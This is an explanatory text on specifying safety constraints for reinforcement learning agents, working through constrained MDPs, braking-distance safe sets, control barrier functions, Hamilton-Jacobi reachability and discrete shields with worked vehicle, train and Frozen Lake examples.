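# Specifying safety constraints for reinforcement learning agents from descriptions of system dynamics

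## Reinforcement learning, system dynamics and safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. Engineers have applied it to robots, vehicles, power grids and chemical processes, where a bad trial can break equipment or injure someone. Before training starts, a designer who wants to prevent this often has a description of how the system changes over time and a short statement of what must not happen. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to use such statements to constrain what the program learns. It borrows heavily from control theory, an older field in which engineers design controllers from equations of motion, and the two fields often use different words for the same thing.

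### The learning problem

The agent is the learning program, and its environment is everything it cannot change at will. If the agent controls a robot, the robot's motors and sensors are part of the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which is a list of facts about the present situation, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a single number, the reward, along with the next state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook that lays out this scheme, gives the example of a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that make a useful chemical. The state is a set of sensor readings plus the ingredients in the vat, an action is a target temperature and a stirring rate, and the reward might be the rate at which the bacteria produce the chemical.

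The agent's policy, usually written π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy can involve chance, in which case π(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. The agent learns by changing its policy in response to the rewards.

The agent does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, which adds up the rewards to come:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

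The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a return of 10. The choice of γ can matter a good deal for safety, because even a certain failure has little effect on the return if it is far enough ahead. In pole-balancing, a standard exercise, a cart moves back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. If the reward is −1 when the pole falls and 0 at all other times, then with γ = 0.9 a fall on the tenth step from now contributes about −0.39 to the return, and a fall on the fiftieth contributes about −0.006.

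A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of this setting. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state may depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything from the past that still affects the future. For a cart on a track, position alone is not enough, because a cart at the 9-metre mark may be standing still or rolling at 5 metres per second, and where it goes next depends on its velocity. Position and velocity together satisfy the condition, at least for a simple cart.

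### Two ways to write down the dynamics

The dynamics of a system are the rule for how its state changes over time, given the agent's actions. Engineers usually write them as a differential equation, x' = f(x, u), where x is the state, u is the action (control theorists say "input") and x' is the rate at which the state changes. For the cart, with position p, velocity v and an acceleration u that the agent sets, the whole description is two lines:

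p' = v
v' = u

To these the designer adds the limits of the machinery, say that u must lie between −4 and 4 metres per second squared.

An agent that acts in steps needs a discrete-time version of the continuous equation of motion. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual conversion, in which the agent reads the state at regular intervals and holds its action constant in between. With an interval of 0.1 seconds, a cart at position 0 that rolls at 2 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared will be at 0.18 metres on the next reading, rolling at 1.6 metres per second. If random disturbances push the cart, the same state and action can lead to different next states, and the equation becomes a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state.

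Where the states are few, a designer can list those probabilities in a table. Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a practice environment from a widely used software library, is a grid of sixteen squares numbered 0 to 15, row by row. The player has to cross the ice from square 0 to square 15 without falling into one of four holes. The ice is slippery. The player goes in the chosen direction with probability 1/3 and slides off to either side with probability 1/3 each. Square 6 has a hole on its left and another on its right, so its part of the table looks like this:

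| Action in square 6 | To square 2 (above) | To square 5 (hole) | To square 7 (hole) | To square 10 (below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Left | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Right | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Down | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Many agents learn without equations or a table describing the system's dynamics. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares families of methods by the prior knowledge each requires. Model-free reinforcement learning, which improves the policy directly from experience, is listed as requiring a reward function and a definition of the states and actions, but no knowledge of the dynamics. Its guarantees are listed as "none intrinsic". A designer who has equations or a table therefore has knowledge that the learning algorithm has no built-in way to use.

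### Forbidden states, cost and the constrained problem

A safety constraint must be stated in a form that a program can check. The most direct way is to define an unsafe set, which contains the states the designer forbids. On the frozen lake, these are squares 5, 7, 11 and 12. Continuous states can't be listed individually, so the designer supplies a function whose sign shows whether a state is unsafe. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which concerns driver assistance in motor racing, uses a margin function g(x) that is negative exactly when the car has failed, for instance by leaving the track or touching another car. For the cart, if a wall stands at the 10-metre mark, the function can be g = 10 − p. Schoellig and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which g ≤ 0 means a state is allowed. If a designer moves a function from one convention to the other without flipping its sign, the permitted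 and forbidden states are swapped.

Labelling states is only one way to define "safe". Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) collect several others in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*. One counts an agent as safe if it acts and generalises as people would wish, which is closer to what most people care about but much harder to put in a form that a program can check. Another counts an agent as safe if it can always get back to where it was, so that every mistake is reversible. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that this definition rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. The objection seems right for most practical uses. For example, a welding robot should be allowed to join two parts even though it cannot undo the weld.

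A cost is a number, separate from the reward, that signals to the agent during training that it has broken or is approaching a safety rule. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 when the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Control theorists, however, commonly use "cost function" to mean the task objective itself. Brunke and colleagues use the term this way and treat the safety constraints separately.

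Put a limit on the cost and the MDP becomes a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Eitan Altman's book of 1999 is the usual reference. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low while keeping throughput high, which is the vocabulary of communication networks more than of robots. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the form that safe reinforcement learning has taken over. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy and C(π) its expected total cost, discounted or not. The problem is then:

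maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

The designer chooses the limit d. Policies that stay within it are feasible, and the agent should learn the best feasible policy. There may be several costs, each with its own limit.

In the frozen lake example, suppose falling into a hole has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted. A fall ends the run, so the total cost of each run is 0 or 1, and C(π) is the probability of falling in. A limit of d = 0.05 therefore allows any policy whose probability of falling in is at most 5% per crossing. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that limits on expected totals do not, in general, make any particular step safe. Stricter forms of constraint exist.

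Keeping a separate cost, rather than subtracting a penalty from the reward, spares the designer from having to choose the size of the penalty in advance. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments for constrained agents, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. This is a good argument for the CMDP,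 but it assumes that the cost measures the right thing.

### The description, the rule and the training number

A designer separately writes down a description of the system, a safety rule and the reward the agent trains on, but discussions of safe agents often conflate the three. In *Frozen Lake*, the description is the table of slips and slides, and the rule is to keep out of the four holes. The reward that comes with the environment is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for a step onto safe ice or into a hole.

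So the reward includes no penalty for falling into a hole, even though the rule against it is clear in the description. A fall lowers the agent's return only because it ends the run before the agent can reach the goal. Imagine two policies that each reach the goal on seven crossings in ten. On the other three, one falls into a hole, while the other wanders on safe ice until it reaches the environment's limit of 100 steps. Without discounting, both have an average return of 0.7, so an agent trained on this reward has no reason to prefer the second.

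The description, the rule and the training number also need different checks. A description is true or false of the system, and the designer can test it by measurement. A rule can't be tested this way, because it is a better or worse statement of what people want. The designer has to ask them, or think of cases that the rule gets wrong. The training number is a tool, and the designer judges it by the behaviour that training produces. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposal for provably safe systems on the distinction between description and rule. It separates a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, from a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable. Any proof of safety then holds relative to the model, so a system with a valid proof can still be dangerous if the model is wrong.

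Schoellig and colleagues likewise separate dynamics, objective and constraints, and add that any of the three may be partly or wholly unknown. In much current work, the dynamics are unknown. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, writes the next state as an unknown function of state and action plus noise, and requires the expected cost to stay below the limit under the true function. The same requirement applies when a designer starts from a written description. The limit applies to the real cart's behaviour, so the designer's equations are useful only to the extent that they describe that behaviour accurately.

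### From description to behaviour

A rule that sorts states into permitted and forbidden cannot be used directly to train an agent, because the agent chooses actions and learns from numerical signals. Someone must first work out which actions in a permitted state lead towards a forbidden one, decide how often the agent may break the rule (perhaps never), and choose what number it receives at each time step. This conversion has five stages.

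| Link | For the cart and the wall | An error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Description and forbidden states | The two equations, brakes of up to 4 metres per second squared, no positions past 10 metres | The track is wet and the brakes are weaker; people also stand on the track, and the rule omits them |
| Safe set | Positions and speeds from which the cart can still stop before the wall | The calculation ignores the delay between one decision and the next |
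| Constraint on the policy | At most one run in a thousand may leave the safe set | The designer meant every run |
| Training signal | A cost of 1 on leaving the safe set | A faulty sensor misses some of the exits |
| Trained behaviour | The policy that the agent has at the end | Training stops before the policy meets the limit |

A safe set is a set of permitted states in which some available action always keeps the system inside the set. It excludes permitted states from which a violation is unavoidable. For example, a cart one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 5 metres per second is still in a permitted position, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer avoid the wall. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, makes the same point about robots among obstacles, where safety also depends on the robot's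 orientation and the obstacles' movement. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes the states that would be safe for a controller without limits from the smaller set that is safe for the system's own controller.

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning say that it only moves the problem of specification from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn costs from human data just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that a cost such as "do not strike a human" should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular widget. Even if they are right, this helps designers specify the rule but does not correct errors in the description of the dynamics. Suppose the brakes deliver 2 metres per second squared instead of the 4 that the designer assumed when computing the safe set. A cart two metres from the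 wall and moving towards it at 4 metres per second is on the edge of that set but needs four metres to stop, so it will hit the wall even if the agent has never violated the constraint.

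## From equations of motion to a set of safe states

A vehicle with position p and speed v moves along a straight track towards a point e. The designer's rule is that the vehicle must not pass e, so p ≤ e. The vehicle never reverses, so v ≥ 0. The controller, which may be a learning agent, chooses an acceleration a between −B (full braking) and A (full acceleration). The dynamics are the same as for the cart in the previous section: p' = v and v' = a. In the calculations that follow, A and B are both 3 metres per second squared.

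### The braking distance

The condition p ≤ e includes some unsafe states. For example, a vehicle 50 metres short of e and travelling at 20 metres per second satisfies it but needs 66.7 metres to stop. Even if the controller brakes fully at once, the vehicle will pass e at 10 metres per second.

In general, a vehicle at speed v stops after v/B seconds of full braking. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2B) metres. The safe set is therefore

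e − p ≥ v²/(2B)

Two things need proof here: that a vehicle inside this set can stay inside, and that no action can save a vehicle outside it. Both follow from the margin h = e − p − v²/(2B), which is the distance that would be left over if the vehicle braked fully from now until it stopped. The margin changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v − va/B = −v(1 + a/B)

Under full braking a = −B, so the margin stays constant and a vehicle that starts inside the set remains there. Because a cannot go below −B, the margin can never grow, so a vehicle whose margin is negative can't recover, and if it stops at all, it stops beyond e.

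Control theorists call any safe set control-invariant, but control invariance alone is a weak requirement. The set of states in which the vehicle is standing still short of e is control-invariant, yet an agent confined to it could never move. The designer wants the largest control-invariant set of permitted states, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* calls the viability kernel. The two halves of the proof above show that the braking set is the viability kernel for this vehicle.

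The same tutorial works through a spacecraft that approaches an obstacle at position 0 with a thrust between −1 and 1. The safety condition is −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0, where x₁ is position and x₂ is velocity. This is the braking condition with B = 1, multiplied by two. When the spacecraft moves backwards, the velocity term must be dropped, leaving −x₁ ≥ 0. Keeping the term would class a spacecraft that is retreating at speed as unsafe.

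Railways use a slightly more general version. Under the European Train Control System, a track-side controller grants each train a stretch of track ending at e, and beyond e the train may go no faster than a speed d, which is zero if it has to stop. Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, proved that a train can respect this limit by braking if and only if

v² − d² ≤ 2B(e − p)

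To slow from 20 to 10 metres per second by the time it reaches e, the example vehicle needs 50 metres.

### A controller that acts at intervals

So far, the controller could brake at any instant. Suppose instead that it can act only every ε seconds. In the worst case, it chooses full acceleration just before the vehicle reaches the last point where it could brake in time, and cannot correct this until ε seconds later.

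During those ε seconds the vehicle covers vε + Aε²/2 metres and its speed rises to v + Aε. It then has to brake from the higher speed, which takes ((v + Aε)² − d²)/(2B) metres. Adding the two distances and collecting terms gives the distance from e at which full acceleration is still safe:

(v² − d²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε)

The first term is the braking distance from before. The last bracket is the distance covered during the interval. Its multiplier is larger than 1 because the vehicle must also lose the speed it gained, which takes more distance the weaker the brakes are compared with the engine.

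With v = 20 metres per second, d = 0 and ε = 0.1 seconds, the required distance is 70.7 metres, against 66.7 without the delay. The correction is small at this interval but grows quickly, and with an interval of one second the vehicle would need 109.7 metres. *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Mitsch, 2023) uses the same formula and acceleration limits, with the 0.1-second interval, to train a driving agent.

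The delay shrinks the region in which the controller may choose any action, but not the safe set itself. A vehicle 68 metres from e can still stop if the controller brakes at this reading. The formula is conservative for milder actions, since at 70 metres the vehicle could accelerate at 1.9 metres per second squared for one interval and still stop in time. The next section covers which actions each state permits when time advances in steps.

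Platzer and Quesel proved that both conditions are exact, meaning that whenever either is violated, a train can break its limit. Yet the official specification of the train system states neither condition, and the first model they built from it does not always prevent collisions. They also proved that a train obeying the added conditions can still reach any point on the track, given the necessary permissions. This second proof matters because a controller could be trivially safe by never letting the train move.

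Their analysis also covers a rule that changes while the train is running. The track-side controller can replace e and d with new values, but the train could not obey some of them. Suppose a train has permission to pass e at 10 metres per second, and the controller then orders it to stop. The new stopping point must be at least 16.7 metres beyond the old e, because the train is allowed to reach e at 10 metres per second and needs that distance to stop. So whoever writes the rule also needs to know the dynamics.

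### Barrier functions

Robot arms and aircraft usually have no simple formula for stopping distance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) names barrier functions and reachability analysis as two ways to build a safety constraint from the dynamics.

A barrier function h is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. The idea goes back to the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that a system stays inside such a set exactly when h never decreases at the set's edge, where h = 0. Nagumo's condition applies only at the edge, so it doesn't restrict the controller before the system gets there. Later work extended it to the interior by requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, but this is far too strict. In the braking example, dh/dt is zero when the vehicle is braking fully or standing still and negative otherwise, so the requirement would rule out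 all other behavior.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the version now in general use. In every state, some available action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh for a positive constant κ. The margin may then shrink, but only in proportion to its size, so it never falls below zero. At the edge the condition reduces to Nagumo's.

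The theorem behind the method is that any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the condition keeps the system in the set. Conversely, if some controller can keep the system in a closed and bounded set, the function defining that set is a barrier function on it, given a regularity condition at the edge. The condition therefore rules out no such set. If noise pushes the system slightly outside, h becomes negative, the right-hand side becomes positive, and the condition requires the margin to grow again. This recovery requires an action that can enlarge the margin, which the braking vehicle does not have.

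The distance to e does not work as h for the vehicle because its derivative, −v, does not contain the action a. With κ = 0.5, the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5(e − p), which the controller cannot influence at that instant. At 20 metres per second, every action satisfies the condition when the vehicle is 50 metres from e, including full acceleration, even though the vehicle is certain to pass e, while no action satisfies it at 30 metres.

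The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate h before the action appears. For e − p it is two, because acceleration affects position only through speed. Ames and colleagues note that most safety constraints on robots have a relative degree above one.

One remedy is to include speed in h. The margin from the braking calculation, h = e − p − v²/(2B), has a derivative that contains a, and the barrier condition becomes a ceiling on the acceleration:

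a ≤ B(κh/v − 1)

At 100 metres and 20 metres per second, h is 33.3 metres. With κ = 0.5, the condition requires a ≤ −0.5, so the vehicle must already be braking gently. The table gives the highest permitted acceleration at 20 metres per second for two values of κ.

| Distance to e (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest a with κ = 0.5 (m/s²) | Highest a with κ = 2 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 (no restriction) |
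| 100 | 33.3 | −0.5 | 3.0 (no restriction) |
| 80 | 13.3 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| 70 | 3.3 | −2.75 | −2.0 |
| 66.7 | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

In both columns, the vehicle stays within the same safe set and brakes fully at its edge, but κ changes how early it has to slow down. The vehicle must start slowing 106.7 metres from e when κ = 0.5, and 76.7 metres from e when κ = 2. The designer has to choose κ because the dynamics do not determine it.

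For agents that act in steps, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, gives the analogous condition h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)h(current state), where η is between 0 and 1. If the vehicle acts every 0.1 seconds and η is 0.05, the ceiling at 100 metres is again about −0.5.

Another remedy keeps the simple h and differentiates it twice. Ames and colleagues call the result an exponential barrier function. For h = e − p the second derivative is −a, and the condition takes the form

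a ≤ k₁(e − p) − k₂v

where k₁ and k₂ are constants chosen by standard methods from control theory. Ames and colleagues report using such functions to keep a simulated two-legged robot on stepping stones, where missing a foothold by a few centimetres means a fall. The recipe is general, but it takes for granted that the machine can produce whatever acceleration the condition demands. With k₁ = 0.25 and k₂ = 1, a vehicle at 50 metres and 20 metres per second would have to brake at 7.5 metres per second squared, and its brakes deliver 3.

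Ames and colleagues describe a third construction for cases where the machine's limits matter. The designer picks a fallback manoeuvre, such as full braking or a swerve, and defines h(x) as the smallest margin the system would have at any later time if it carried out that manoeuvre from x. If the vehicle brakes fully, its margin e − p is smallest when it comes to rest, where it equals e − p − v²/(2B), with p and v taken at the start of braking. This gives the earlier h without the designer having to guess it.

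If the equations of motion have no closed-form solution, a computer can simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the current state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* recommends this for complex systems because a short simulation usually takes little computation and the designer can update it when the surroundings change. However, the simulation becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. The resulting set of safe states also depends on how effective the manoeuvre is. If a car's fallback is to brake in a straight line, the method classifies states as unsafe when braking would fail, even if swerving would have prevented a crash.

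### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability removes the dependence on one manoeuvre by considering all of them. It assigns to each state the worst future margin under the best actions. Let g be the designer's margin function, here e − p. The value, in the notation of *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, is the highest achievable minimum:

V(x) = max over policies of the minimum of g over all future times, starting from x

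The safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more. For the vehicle, V is e − p − v²/(2B), because full braking is the best policy. At 50 metres and 20 metres per second, V is −16.7, so even full braking stops the vehicle 16.7 metres beyond e.

The method also extends to disturbances. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the calculation as a game in which the controller tries to raise the worst margin and an opponent, representing disturbances such as wind and slopes, tries to lower it. If a slope can reduce the vehicle's braking deceleration by up to 1 metre per second squared, the opponent always applies the full reduction, and the stopping distance at 20 metres per second rises from 66.7 to 100 metres.

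*Ensuring Safety of Nonlinear Sampled Data Systems* notes that many reachability algorithms for nonlinear systems assume the controller observes the state continuously and can change its action instantly. The braking example started with the same idealisation. The paper gives an algorithm for controllers that act at intervals.

In discrete steps, V satisfies a recursive equation:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over actions of V(next state) }

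In words, the worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin after the next step. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a similar recursion, the Bellman equation, but it adds rewards instead of taking a minimum. The difference matters because large margins can offset a crash in a sum. A vehicle with margins of 50, 30, −1 and 40 metres has a larger total than one with four margins of 5 metres, but only the second vehicle stayed on the safe side of e.

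The recursion is unsuitable for learning as it stands because it can have more than one solution. Consider a vehicle parked 10 metres short of e whose only action is to stay there. The true value of this state is 10, but every number up to 10 satisfies its equation, V = min{10, V}. A learning program that starts with a guess of −5 will compute min{10, −5} = −5 at every update and never reach 10.

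Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, repaired this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Their equation, which *λ-Reachability* (2026) restates with the signs reversed, is

V(x) = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over actions of V(next state) }

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ, it ends now and only the present margin counts. For the parked vehicle with γ = 0.9, a guess of −5 becomes 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, then −2.15, and approaches 10 as the error shrinks by a tenth at each update. In general, each update multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ, which makes it a contraction. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. In *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, Akametalu,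 Ghosh and colleagues also use a related discounted problem to speed up conventional numerical methods.

However, discounting can make an unsafe state appear safe. Suppose the margin is 10 metres now, but whatever the controller does, the vehicle will be 1 metre past e at the next reading and will stay there. The true value is −1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1, so the calculation classes a state one step from certain failure as safe. With γ = 0.99, it is −0.89, which has the right sign. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true value, but each update corrects less of the error, so learning slows down.

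According to *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Fisac and colleagues obtain convergence by adding the discount ad hoc, and lose the exact meaning of the value. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted equation whose solution is zero at the same states as the true value, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states stays the same. In numerical experiments, its results agreed closely with conventional solutions.

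### Learning the value from trials

The conventional way to compute V is to divide the state space into a grid and solve the equation at every point. Reinforcement learning replaces the grid with sampled experience. The program keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the value of taking action a in state x. The agent, usually in a simulator, takes an action, and the program records the margin g(x) and the next state x'. From these it computes a target:

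y = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over a' of Q(x', a') }

It then moves Q(x, a) a small part of the way towards y, and repeats this over many steps. This is Q-learning with a different target. When there are too many states to store separately, a neural network, which *CrossSafe* calls a safety critic, replaces the table. The action with the highest Q in a state is the safest one, so the result includes a policy as well as a safe set.

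The procedure needs the margin function and a way to generate transitions, but no equations. A designer who has equations can use them to build the simulator. Fisac and colleagues checked the safety results from Q-learning against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extended the approach to tasks where the agent must both reach a goal and avoid failure, and proved that the learning algorithm converges under conditions like those for ordinary Q-learning. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies the approach to road vehicles, and learns the discounted value because a grid would be too large.

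Convergence proofs of this kind apply to the exact equation and unlimited experience. A neural network trained for a limited time can still be wrong about states that were rare in its training, which may well include the near-collisions that matter most. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, says that learning a good estimate takes many samples, which makes it hard to guarantee safety when an agent learns on a real machine and can make only a few attempts.

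### Choosing between the two

A designer who uses a barrier function needs the equations of motion, normally in a form where the action enters linearly, and the function h. Reachability on a grid needs the equations and the margin g, and the computer then finds the safe set. The learned version needs only g and transition data. Reachability therefore requires less ingenuity from the designer but much more computation.

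The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, each added variable multiplies the number of points by 100. For barrier functions, one alternative is to assume that h is a polynomial and search for its coefficients, which Ames and colleagues describe for systems with polynomial dynamics. The number of coefficients grows much more slowly than the number of grid points.

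| State variables | Points in a grid with 100 per variable | Coefficients of a degree-four polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 15 |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 210 |
| 18 | 10³⁶ | 7,315 |

The comparison makes the polynomial look somewhat better than it is. Finding suitable coefficients takes far more computation than their number suggests, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* rates the computation required as moderate to high. A low-degree polynomial may also fit the true safe set badly, in which case the search finds a smaller set and the agent has less room to act. Once the designer has h, though, using it takes little computation, because the controller checks only one inequality at each step.

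Exact reachability is the least cautious method that is still safe. Its safe set is the viability kernel, and it permits any action until the state reaches the boundary of that set. A barrier function can add caution by using a smaller set or by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. For the vehicle, both methods use the same set, so all the extra caution comes from κ. A controller that starts braking at 66.7 metres needs the full 3 metres per second squared from its brakes, while one that starts at 106.7 metres can still stop in time if the brakes are somewhat weaker. A learned value guarantees neither safety nor extra caution, because its errors can fall on either side of the true boundary.

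I think this trade-off is easy to judge for a system with two or three variables, where the grid is computationally feasible and gives the right answer.

For larger systems, designers usually have to either find a barrier function or use a learned value function that no one can fully check.

### Barrier functions in current reinforcement learning

Finding the barrier function remains the main difficulty. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) reports that most barrier-based methods use information about the system model, that many assume a known barrier function, and that deriving one by hand is difficult even when the designer knows the constraints. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026)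 recovers barrier functions from observations of experts and says that designing them analytically "can be time-consuming and esoteric".

In *NLBAC*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2025) train the policy to satisfy the barrier function's condition at every state if the designer supplies such a function. If not, they train a barrier function together with the policy. They criticise earlier methods for using the continuous-time condition with agents that act in discrete steps, and instead use a discrete version that looks several steps ahead when the relative degree is above one.

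An agent with several constraints may reach a state in which no action satisfies all of them, a difficulty that does not appear in the single-vehicle example. For instance, the direct way to the goal may lead through an obstacle. When the designer has supplied the barrier function, the algorithm switches in such states to a backup policy that it trains on the safety constraint alone. In four standard tasks, the algorithm reduced safety violations and needed less experience than the methods it was compared with.

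Other methods require less prior knowledge. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a policy and a barrier function together under unknown dynamics, and uses new experience to improve the barrier function during training. Kaypak and colleagues assume that the dynamics and the safe set are unknown to the agent, but that it has a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. Their program learns a model of the dynamics and a barrier function from this data. It then uses both to plan, discarding any plan in which the expected value of h falls too fast.

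Because the dynamics are random, Kaypak and colleagues give a probabilistic guarantee. They derive an upper bound on the chance that the system leaves the safe set within a given number of steps, assuming that the barrier condition holds at every step. The bound can be loose. Suppose a system starts at h = 1, the top of the learned function's range, h varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05 per step, and the expected margin shrinks by 1% per step. Over 100 steps, an earlier bound that uses only the function's range limits the chance of leaving to 86%, while the new bound, for normally distributed disturbances, limits it to about 61%. For a system like this, evidence that the method is safe would have to come from trials. In their simulations, the method outperformed those they compared it with.

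## From discrete transitions to a list of permitted actions

If a system has finitely many states and actions, a program can find its safe set exactly, without a barrier function or a learned value. The program needs the designer's list of unsafe states and, for each state and action, the possible next states.

### Deleting states until nothing changes

The program takes three steps:

1. Start with all states that are not unsafe.
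2. Delete every state in which each available action may lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

The remaining states form the safe set. In each of them, the permitted actions are those that can lead only to states in the safe set. The table of permitted actions is a shield, because a program can check it at every step and block any other action.

Each pass except the last removes at least one state, so the procedure always ends. Every remaining state then has an action that keeps the system inside the set of remaining states. This set is also as large as possible, because from a state deleted in pass k, the system can end up in an unsafe state within k steps whatever the agent does.

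Suppose, for example, that a vehicle moves along a track divided into cells. Its state is (d, v), where d is the number of cells left before the end of the permitted track and v is its speed in cells per step. At each step the agent raises the speed by 1, holds it or lowers it by 1, and the vehicle then moves forward by its new speed. The vehicle may not reverse. A state is unsafe if d is negative.

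From (5, 4), full braking leads to (2, 3), then (0, 2), then one cell past the end. The first pass deletes (0, 2), because even full braking takes the vehicle past the end in one step. With (0, 2) gone, the second pass deletes (2, 3), and the third deletes (5, 4). The table shows the shortest distance that remains after each pass.

| Speed | Start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
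| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

A fourth pass changes nothing at these speeds. The last column matches the formula d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, because a braking vehicle covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 cells. At speed 4, the shield permits braking at a distance of 6 cells or more, holding speed at 10 or more, and accelerating at 15 or more.

### Which speed moves the vehicle

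The vehicle above changes its speed before it moves. If it moved first, at its old speed, braking from speed 4 would cover 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells instead of 6, and the safe set would become d ≥ v(v + 1)/2. The continuous braking distance from the previous section, v²/(2B) with B = 1, is 8 cells, halfway between the two. Simulators use both semi-implicit Euler, which moves the vehicle at its new speed, and forward Euler, which uses the old speed.

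So the coding convention changes the safety rule, even though the equations of motion and the forbidden positions are the same. If the real vehicle needs 8 cells to stop, a shield built with the new-speed convention will let it reach (6, 4) and then overshoot by two cells. The old-speed convention is too cautious and keeps the vehicle off two cells of usable track.

The two answers differ by the distance the vehicle covers in one step. The vehicle in the previous section travels at 20 metres per second, so the difference is 2 metres with 0.1-second steps and 20 metres with one-second steps.

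### Brakes that sometimes fail

Suppose each attempt to brake has a 0.1 probability of failing, which would leave the speed unchanged. From (6, 4), under the new-speed convention, the vehicle has no distance to spare, so it needs four successful attempts in a row. The probability of a crash is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

More distance lowers this probability but never to zero, because the brakes could fail every time. The deletion procedure does not factor in how unlikely that is, so it deletes (0, 1) in the first pass, (1, 1) in the second and eventually every state in which the vehicle is moving. The resulting absolute shield, which allows no risk, permits a stationary vehicle only to stay where it is.

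The same thing happens on the frozen lake. The first pass deletes square 6 because every action there may end in a hole. Squares 10 and 9 are deleted next, and eventually only the top row and the goal remain. The only permitted action in the top row is "up", so the player slides along the edge of the lake and cannot reach the goal.

### Limits on risk

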